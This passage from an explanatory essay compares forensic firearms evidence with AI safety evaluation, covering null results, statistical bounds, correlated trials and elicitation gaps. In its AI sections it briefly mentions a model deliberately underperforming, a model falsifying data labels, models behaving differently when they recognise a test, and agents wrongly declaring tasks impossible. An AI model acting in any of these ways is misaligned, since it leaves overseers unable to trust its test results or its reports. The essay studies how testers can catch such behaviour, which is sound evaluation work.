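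| Study and item | Matches eliminated | Non-matches eliminated | Likelihood ratio | Remaining probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.37% | 65.2% | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, cartridge cases | 1.76% | 48.5% | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, bullets | 2.92% | 33.8% | 0.086 | 7.9% |

For the bullets, the usual count treats every inconclusive verdict on a non-match as a correct negative, which puts the specificity at over 99 percent. The ratio then appears to be about 0.029, and the remaining probability of a match appears to be 2.9 percent instead of 7.9. Examiners eliminated only a third of the non-matching bullets, so an elimination is weaker evidence of a non-match than that specificity suggests.

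An examiner's inconclusive verdict can be evidence against a match. Guyll and colleagues found such verdicts far more common for non-matches than for matches, and calculated a likelihood ratio of 0.18, which means that an inconclusive verdict divides the odds of a match by about 5.6. The factor was 3.2 for a Beretta pistol and 55.8 for a HiPoint, whose marks are easier to compare. They worry that jurors will dismiss inconclusive verdicts as uninformative, although they favour the defendant, and want prosecutors to disclose them.

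The Houston laboratory's figures also differ greatly between types of evidence. Neuman and colleagues report on mock cases, with known answers, that the laboratory mixed into its examiners' ordinary work. The examiners called 57 percent of matching bullets and 82 percent of non-matching bullets inconclusive, a ratio of about 0.69. For cartridge cases, the shares were 5 and 66 percent, a ratio of about 0.08. An inconclusive verdict was therefore weak evidence against a match for bullets but fairly strong evidence for cartridge cases. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were few comparisons and many came from the same mock cases.

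The equivalent in AI testing would be to exclude all runs that ended in a refusal, a timeout or a broken tool, or count them as correct negatives, and then report the test's accuracy as if those runs had given conclusive results.

### The last gun in the pool

Cuellar points out that a wrong elimination can incriminate a suspect, although courts that regard false negatives as harmless assume it can only help one. Suppose detectives have seized several guns and believe that one fired the fatal bullet. If the examiner eliminates all but one, the detectives may conclude that the remaining gun is the murder weapon, even though its marks were too poor for an identification. This reasoning is valid only if the murder weapon was among those seized and every elimination was correct.

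In a hypothetical case, guns A, B and C each have a 25 percent chance of being the murder weapon, and there is a 25 percent chance that the weapon is a gun the police never found. The examiner eliminates A and B but has not compared C. If the two eliminations are independent, the ratio of 0.086 from the table lowers the probabilities for A and B to about 4 percent each and raises those for C and the missing gun to 46 percent each. The eliminations are equally likely whether C or the missing gun was the weapon, so they cannot favour one over the other. Perfect eliminations would leave C and the missing gun at 50 percent each.

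Now suppose the pool really is closed, so one of the three guns must be the murder weapon. Eliminating A and B then raises the probability that C is the weapon from a third to about 85 percent. The other 15 percent is the chance that the examiner eliminated the murder weapon by mistake. With a closed pool of ten guns and nine eliminations, the probability for the last gun would be only 56 percent, because the examiner would have had nine chances to make that mistake.

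Cuellar sees the same risk in database searches, where an examiner gets a ranked list of candidates and may choose the closest match even if it is poor. Eyewitnesses do something similar when they pick the person in a line-up who looks most like the culprit, whether or not the culprit is there. Cuellar recommends that examiners not know that there is a pool of guns or how many it contains, and that they warn investigators against identifying a gun by elimination.

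Researchers have built the same assumption into their studies. Guyll and colleagues note that nearly all earlier studies of cartridge cases had a closed-set design, in which every item has a match in the set. An examiner can then succeed by picking the closest candidate, which would be inappropriate in real cases. Figures in the presidential advisers' table, which Cuellar reproduces, suggest that closed-set tests are much easier. In four closed-set studies of firearms, the false positive rate among definite verdicts was about 1 in 5,100, and examiners called 0.2 percent of comparisons inconclusive. In the 2014 Ames study, where an item might have no match, the corresponding figures were 1 in 66 and 33.7 percent. The studies differed in other ways too, but a gap this large is a good reason to distrust the closed-set results.

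A tester makes the same mistake by ruling out refusals and broken tools as causes of a model's failure, then concluding that the model lacks the ability without considering that it may have underperformed deliberately.

### Examiners who know it is a test

The examiners in the Ames studies and in the study by Guyll and colleagues were volunteers who knew that researchers would check their answers. They therefore had a reason to be careful, and "inconclusive" is a safe answer to a difficult comparison. Suppose that examiners wrongly eliminate 6 of every 100 matches in ordinary work, but call four of those six inconclusive when they know they are being tested. A study that does not count inconclusive verdicts as errors would report a false negative rate of 2 percent, a third of the rate in ordinary work.

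There is indirect evidence of such an effect. According to Undark, firearm examiners surveyed in 2022 estimated that about 20 percent of their casework verdicts were inconclusive, while rates in studies have exceeded 50 percent. But the studies may also have used harder comparisons, as the later Ames study did on purpose.

The Houston laboratory's mock cases offered a more direct comparison. Since December 2015, staff outside the firearms section have prepared these cases to look like police submissions, using invisible ultraviolet marks to track which gun fired what. Examiners know that some of their cases are mock, but not which ones. Undark reports that the laboratory's director gave a gift card to anyone who spotted a mock case and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. One examiner recognised a test by the smell of the gun, which seemed too old for the case.

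In 2025 Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and members of the Houston team published an analysis of the data. According to Undark, 3 of the 11 examiners had recognised mock samples, and examiners who realised they were being tested were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive". Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked with Scurich, wrote in a letter to the journal that the data showed that error-rate studies, as researchers had so far conducted them, were not valid.

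That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The analysis depends on a few examiners in one laboratory, and whether they recognised a test was not randomised. A sample odd enough for examiners to recognise as a test might also be harder to judge, which would produce more inconclusive verdicts even if examiners behaved no differently. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory and co-authored the analysis, told Undark that the results might not generalise to the roughly 900 examiners in the country.

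Other researchers were more critical. Guyll wrote to Undark that several issues made it impossible to draw firm conclusions from the data. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that judging one laboratory's blind tests against national studies with specific designs was "comparing apples to oranges", and complained that the paper had quoted his testimony without important context. The editor of the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, which published the analysis, told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation because of concerns about the paper. The investigation was under way in March 2026. Unless it clears the analysis, the 43.5 percent figure deserves little weight.

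The Houston data also do not show that examiners make many wrong eliminations when they don't know they are being tested. Neuman and colleagues report that the laboratory's examiners wrongly eliminated none of 386 matches and wrongly identified none of 143 non-matches, but called 31 percent of the matches and 74 percent of the non-matches inconclusive. Two examiners had to agree on every verdict, whereas the Ames studies asked participants to work without their laboratories' usual review, so the error rates are not directly comparable. The Houston team also deliberately made many of its mock cases difficult, and warns that the share of inconclusive verdicts may not be typical of real casework.

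Monson, Smith and Peters, FBI researchers who worked on the later Ames study, defend its use of volunteers in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2023). They explain that the rules protecting human subjects required participants to know that they were in a study, and add that there is no empirical basis for assuming that volunteers perform better than other examiners. The second point answers the criticism that volunteers are unusually good examiners, but an examiner might still behave differently when they know they are being tested.

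Examiners can also be influenced by knowing a colleague's answer. Laboratories often have a second examiner verify the first one's conclusion, and *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only empirical study of this practice for firearms. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when that examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. Two eliminations from examiners who conferred may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The same reasoning applies to two AI tests that share a blind spot.

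AI evaluators would repeat the mistake if they measured a model's behaviour in tests it can recognise and assumed that it behaves the same way in ordinary use.

### Jurors and missing gunshot residue

People weighing a null result may not make good use of the search's detection rate, even when they know it. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered the case of a defendant accused of firing a gun. Investigators had searched the defendant for gunshot residue and found none. The researchers varied how likely the search was to detect residue on someone who had fired a gun.

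In the first experiment, with 115 undergraduates, the detection probability was 0, 50 or 100 percent. The students were less likely to convict when it was 100 percent than when it was 0, as they should have been. But Temple Law School's summary reports no significant difference between 50 percent and 0 in verdicts or in ratings of the evidence. The students gave a negative result little or no weight even when the test would have detected half of all shooters.

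Some of the students also heard an expert emphasise either that a failed search is useful for judging what probably happened or that it cannot prove anything by deduction. Neither message significantly changed how much weight the students gave the evidence.

The second experiment tested 420 people called for jury service, using detection probabilities of 0, 50, 60, 90 and 100 percent. If the search never finds residue on an innocent person, the likelihood ratios for a clean result are 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The jurors convicted more often at 0 or 50 percent than at 100 percent, but verdicts did not differ between the middle groups. Jurors should have treated 50 and 90 percent detection quite differently, because a clean result is five times as strong at 90 percent.

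The researchers suggest that jurors use a crude three-step scale. They ignore a failed search that could not have found anything, give great weight to one that could not have missed, and give moderate weight to everything in between. The results fit this explanation, but the lack of a difference between the middle groups is itself a null result. If the researchers divided the 420 jurors evenly, each group had only 84 people, and the experiment could have missed a modest difference. A verdict is also an insensitive measure, since a juror can become more doubtful about guilt and still vote the same way.

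An AI company would make the same error if, when deciding whether to release a model, it counted passing a test that catches half of dangerous models the same as passing one that catches 90 percent, treating both as "some reassurance."

Psychologists have found a more general tendency to pay less attention to what is missing than to what is present. *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (Eerland, 2012), a thesis named after this tendency, reviews decades of research on it. Researchers first described the effect in pigeons, which learned more easily when a signal's presence predicted food than when its absence did. Later experiments with people gave similar results. Students who were shown pairs of three-letter groups and asked which was the "good" one easily discovered a rule that depended on a letter being present, but they failed to discover the equivalent rule when the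 letter had to be absent.

Eerland and Eric Rassin then tested the effect with a case file about a fistfight. Some participants read about an extra investigation, such as a search for the suspect's fingerprints on the clothes of the victim and his girlfriend. In other versions, the investigators looked for facts that would help the suspect, such as a witness's ulterior motive for giving incriminating testimony. Investigations that found something changed participants' judgements of guilt more than those that found nothing.

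Giving less weight to absent evidence is not necessarily irrational, and Eerland argues that it is irrational only some of the time. A failed search is often weaker evidence than a successful one. For example, finding no fingerprints on clothing may be only weak evidence that someone was not in a fight. To show a bias, an experiment would need to compare the weight people give a failed search with the weight it deserves. The gunshot-residue experiments could do this because they specified the detection probability.

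Giving a non-match too little weight can have serious consequences. Eerland describes the case of Kees B., a Dutch man convicted in 2001 of raping and murdering a ten-year-old girl. He had confessed but soon retracted it, and the DNA at the crime scene did not match his. He spent four years in prison before another man admitted to the murder and was found to match the DNA. In a violent attack where the killer is likely to leave DNA, finding a stranger's DNA and none of the suspect's is strong evidence of innocence, and the court gave it far too little weight.

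## How many failed trials bound a rate

A firearms examiner compares a pair of bullets once or twice, but an AI tester can set a model the same kind of task hundreds of times. If the model fails every time, the number of failures limits how high its success rate could be. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt will fail *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5 percent, testers who saw only failures can exclude a success rate of *p* or more with 95 percent confidence. The boundary is

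upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 trials, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of this result at a 1% success rate | Chance at a 0.1% success rate |
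|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 299 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 5% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% | under 0.1% | 5% |

So 100 failures exclude rates above about 3 percent, 299 exclude 1 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to exclude 0.1 percent.

A 1 percent success rate can still be dangerous, because someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to. Rare misbehaviour is also easy to miss in testing. At the rate Apollo measured, Apollo would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing Astra falsify data labels even once.

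The 95 percent describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this model is safe. To estimate that probability, testers also need a prior and a likelihood ratio. If "dangerous" means succeeding 1 percent of the time and a harmless model never succeeds, 299 failures have a likelihood ratio of 0.05. If "dangerous" means succeeding 0.1 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.74, and the same failures are weak evidence of safety. The sensitivity of a test made of repeated trials therefore depends on the success rate it is meant to detect.

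In many cases even an acceptable model misbehaves occasionally, so the question is whether its rate is high or low. Kaur calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A run with no harmful outputs has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07 when comparing a harm rate of 1 percent with one of 0.5 percent, but 0.77 when comparing 0.1 percent with 0.05 percent. Even one harmful output in 520 would favour a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent, with a ratio of about 0.15, because a model with a 1 percent rate would be expected to produce about five.

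These bounds apply only to the conditions tested, and better elicitation can raise the success rate. Kaur points out that finding no harm on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate for a different set unless something links the two. In a comparison of two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

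### Testing for absence

Whether 299 failures are enough depends on the rate a developer needs to exclude. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML workshop paper, 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer sets a safety threshold and starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above it, which puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The developer can conclude that the rate is lower only if as few successes as it observed would be improbable at the threshold.

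The test can also allow for some successes, but with a threshold of 1 percent, allowing one raises the number of trials required from 299 to 473. Planning for a success can make sense, because a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, well below the threshold, has a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials. A developer who had planned on zero successes would then be unable to clear it. With 473 trials and one success allowed, the chance of clearing the same model rises from 74 to 92 percent.

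Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered. The evaluations were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Testers can save trials by using a sequential probability ratio test, in which they update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop when it becomes small or large enough. To compare a rate of 1 percent with one of 0.1 percent, they multiply the ratio by about 0.991 after each failure and by 10 after each success. If they stop at 1/20 or at 20, each kind of error has a probability of at most 5 percent. A model that never succeeds passes after 332 trials, while two successes in the first 179 are enough to reject it. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent needs about 420 trials on average, compared with 628 for a fixed-size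 test of similar accuracy. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40 percent on average when the capability is truly absent.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends sequential tests for model evaluation generally, because fixed-size benchmarks are wasteful for some purposes and unreliable for others. But the tests' error rates hold only if testers fix the stopping rule in advance, rather than continuing until the results look good.

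Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to clear a dangerous model by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the permitted error rate for each test falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and excluding a 1 percent rate takes 528 straight failures instead of 299. Simes's correction is less strict, but both make it harder to declare a model safe, which is appropriate when the starting assumption is that the model is dangerous.

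### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 trial

In trials of whether AI helps people, researchers normally assume that the AI makes no difference. They randomly give some participants an AI model and the internet, give the others only the internet, and compare the results. A difference is *statistically significant* if one at least as large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. When researchers make several comparisons, the Bonferroni correction divides that 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons, which makes danger harder to detect.

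OpenAI's first large trial of this kind compared biology experts and students with and without GPT-4 on written research tasks related to biological threats, with 100 participants in four groups of 25. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. In the dispute that followed, Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the results would have been significant without the Bonferroni correction OpenAI had applied for its many comparisons.

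Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that the correction is meant for studies that run many unrelated tests without a clear prior hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate, and Marcus expected a simple test on the combined accuracy scores to give a significant result.

Marcus's objection is persuasive for a safety test, where missing a real danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend lenient corrections for the same reason, and recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected results. But the choice of correction did not change the estimated effect, which they summarize as participants with GPT-4 scoring 1.15 times as high as those without. A significant result would have made it more credible that GPT-4 helped, but would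 not have shown that a 15 percent improvement was dangerous.

### A laboratory trial with nine successes

A trial's *power*, or sensitivity, is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Power depends on the number of participants and on how often they succeed.

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much longer trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a set of biology tasks, 77 with AI and 76 with only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent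 confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected far more successes. They planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, which would have given the trial 90 percent power with about 75 people per group. Outside experts and forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the low success rate they observed, Hong and colleagues put the power at about 36 percent if AI doubled the odds of success and 73 percent if it tripled them, and they call the trial underpowered. Active Site's plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

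These power figures imply that a non-significant result is about 0.67 times as probable if AI doubles the odds of success as if it has no effect, and about 0.28 times as probable if AI triples them. The counts themselves give lower likelihood ratios, and so stronger evidence against effects of this size, because they also show that the AI group did slightly worse. Given nine successes in total, a split of four with AI and five without is 0.42 times as probable if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect, and 0.16 times as probable if it triples them.

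Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant across all participants. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They fitted this model after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. They conclude that the AI models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit.

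Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test as a better way to support a claim of no danger. Before the trial, researchers choose the smallest effect that would worry them, and afterwards they check whether the data exclude it. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend enough participants for 95 percent power at that effect, and they give a fivefold improvement as an example of a worrying effect. The Active Site interval ends at 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold increase for these participants and models, but not a doubling. A developer who considered a doubling dangerous would need a larger trial or easier tasks.

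The result still surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, one of the trial's co-authors reports in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents knew the result and each other's forecasts. A modest reduction seems about right, because the trial provides evidence against a large effect but little evidence about a small one.

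Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Both findings can be correct, since a person may answer questions well and still fail at laboratory work.

The Active Site result also applies to models that are now well out of date. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations and finds that bad advice from the models may explain part of the null result. The models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

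### Why correlated trials count for less

The bounds assume independent trials, but test questions often come in families. A tester may write 20 templates and produce 25 variants of each, giving 500 prompts. If a model refuses one variant it will probably refuse the others, so the 500 refusals contain less information than 500 unrelated ones. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

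design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts per family and *ρ* measures how strongly responses within a family are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective number of trials is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4. The 500 prompts then count as about 147 trials, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.6 percent to about 2 percent. Kaur warns that using the effective number this way is an approximation, and prefers a model that represents the correlation directly.

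The correlation can be far stronger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation among questions from the same rule averaged 0.896 across 30 models, which gives a design effect of about 40. Thousands of questions therefore gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

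Asking the same question again may add almost no evidence. As the number of repeats grows, the effective number of trials approaches 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between repeats. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this for AI models that rate the same item repeatedly. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

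The unit that testers count also matters. In Kaur's example, from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, Anthropic tried 328 prompts, and four produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But users receive individual responses. Anthropic sampled five per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate of harmful responses.

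*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of the AI system. These models measure uncertainty more efficiently when they fit the data, but they require more assumptions than simpler methods.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

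Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so counting unwanted responses in a test cannot rule out behaviours rare enough to appear only in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates, for each test query, the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour, even if it never did so in the test. One can estimate this by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful response.

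A few queries usually carry most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They found that it tends to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. To make a forecast, the researchers transform the ten highest values in the test set so that the relationship becomes a straight line, then fit that line and extend it.

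When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of experiments on the riskiest single query, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time. In a safety test, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it because it creates false confidence.

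A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that close can still be far more useful than 900 trials with no misbehavior, which on their own permit any rate up to 0.33 percent. The forecasts depend on the ten riskiest queries, so an unusual test set can skew them. They also assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the misuse experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that the test queries do not resemble, the test results may show no trend to extrapolate.

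Other methods estimate the risk from a single query more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It alters the model's internal activity to make harmful output more frequent, samples from the altered model, and then corrects for how much more likely each output had become. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples responses in stages without altering the model, and devotes more of the sampling to unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

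To estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps that each have a probability of one in ten give an event with a probability of one in a million, and testers can measure each step with a modest number of samples. An error at any step carries through to the final estimate.

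## The gap between what a test obtained and what the model can do

Three hundred straight failures are evidence that a model rarely succeeds, but only with the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers used. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance the testers obtained and the performance someone could obtain with more effort or skill.

Its size depends on who that someone is. If *T* is the score that the testers obtained, and *A* is the best score that a particular actor could obtain from the same model within a stated budget and time, then

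elicitation gap for that actor = *A* − *T*

The same test might leave a gap of 20 points for a state agency with a year to work on the model and none for a teenager with an afternoon. The gap is negative if the testers are better at elicitation than the actor.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that malicious actors differ in their technical skill, their computing resources, and the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that ties the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of the actors in each threat model, but finds that the framework could describe those resources in more detail. Without that detail, nobody can work out the gap between what a test obtained and what those actors could get the model to do.

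### How a gap hides a dangerous model

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if a well-resourced attacker could get it to solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Testers with a basic set-up see the model solve 38 and report a null result. Another team, with better prompts, more tools and ten times as much compute, gets the same model to solve 61. The first team's result was 23 tasks below what an attacker as good as the second team could get from the model.

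If the basic set-up lowers the scores of 100 dangerous models by 23 points each, only those that the attacker could get to at least 73 would reach 50 in the test. If 30 of the 100 are that capable, the test's sensitivity is 30 percent. With no false alarms, a null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 and lowers a 20 percent prior only to about 15 percent. If a better set-up reduces the gap to 3 points and misses only 10 of the 100 models, the ratio is 0.10 and the same prior falls to 2.4 percent.

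The test misses models that are only just dangerous. Developers usually produce a somewhat stronger model every few months, so the first one to cross a danger threshold is likely to be only just over it. A test's average sensitivity across all dangerous models may therefore overstate its chance of catching the next release if that model is dangerous.

### Where the gap comes from

Refusals can account for nearly all of the gap between a model's test score and what it can do. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran AI models three times each on the 39 hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 runs and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 and scored 9.4 percent, while the older GPT-5.5, which seldom refused, scored 94.1 percent. Sol's score amounts to 11 successful runs, and it refused in all but 11, so it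 succeeded whenever it made an attempt. Those exercises may have been easier, but the low score clearly doesn't measure Sol's skill. On defensive investigations, Sol never refused and scored 91.4 percent, while Fable refused in 5 of 93 runs and scored 88.4 percent.

Weak prompts also lower scores, and improving them can be cheap. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open model that solved 58 percent of a set of beginners' hacking exercises in a single attempt. They improved on this baseline by more than 40 percent with eight hours on a high-end AI chip, which cost under $36. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure rather than simply try again. Part of the gain comes from allowing several attempts instead of one.

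Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, and it then did better on exercises it had not seen. A test without further training misses this kind of gain.

Missing tools matter most when the model lacks information. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. Adding a web browser and removing refusals produced most of the improvement in biology. The browser hardly helped in hacking exercises, where the model did not try to use it 74 percent of the time and found useful information only 4 percent of the time.

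Testers also limit computing time, usually by capping the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that a model can read and write. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it when the cap was below 30 million tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens increased the average score by 11.9 points. On 12 advanced mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, though the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, a 600-fold increase added only 0.3 points.

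### Agents that stop too early

A larger budget helps only if the model uses it. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, November 2026) reports how much two models achieve after the point where they would normally stop. It uses a benchmark on exploiting software flaws that gives credit for partial progress. Under the benchmark's original rules, a run ends when the model stops working, for example because it declares further progress impossible. More than 90 percent of runs ended this way with budget left.

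On 21 of the tasks, one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, earned 32.4 percent of the available credit under the original rules, 53.3 percent when told to continue, and 67.0 percent with the researchers' best method. The other, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, earned 25.3, 49.1 and 51.8 percent in the same three conditions. For DeepSeek, the extra work raised the average cost of a run from $0.21 to about $3.

The models' judgement of what was impossible was unreliable. In the cases that Kang and colleagues compared, DeepSeek later achieved about 11 percent of the steps it had declared impossible, and MiMo about 14 percent. A tester who ends the test at such a declaration may record a null result that spending another dollar or two would have overturned.

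The table shows how much scores rose in several of these experiments. The DeepSeek figure from Kassianik and colleagues comes from counting only successes that cost at most $0.80, then raising that limit to $2.10.

| Study | Test | What changed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Software exploitation, MiMo | Continued after stopping, best method | 34.6 |
| Kang and colleagues | Software exploitation, DeepSeek | Continued after stopping, best method | 26.5 |
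| McFadyen and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, six models | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 11.9 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Hacking exercises, DeepSeek | $0.80 to $2.10 per run | 10.3 |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Medical advice, six models | 16,000 to 10 million tokens | 0.3 |

Adding the same number of points to every score would not correct for the gap. Several small shortfalls can also combine into a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) calculates that if a test falls short in nine independent respects and retains 95 percent of the model's performance in each, it obtains 63 percent overall (0.95⁹). At 90 percent each, it obtains 39 percent. The paper cautions that real shortfalls interact, and that strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another.

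### Improvements that come after the test

Even a test that used every known method can later prove to have understated what a finished model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure the gains from such methods. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement.

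One technique had a model propose 100 solutions to a maths problem while a second, specially trained copy picked the most promising. With this technique, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed one with 175 billion. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the technique improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase would have, and any extra training they needed typically used under 1 percent of the original training compute.

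These are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the published results they used may come from tests on which each technique works especially well. A high factor can also mean that extra training does little for that test. Developers have since built some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into the models themselves, so the 2023 figures do not measure today's gap. But the pattern has continued. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model.

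### Removing refusals and training for the worst case

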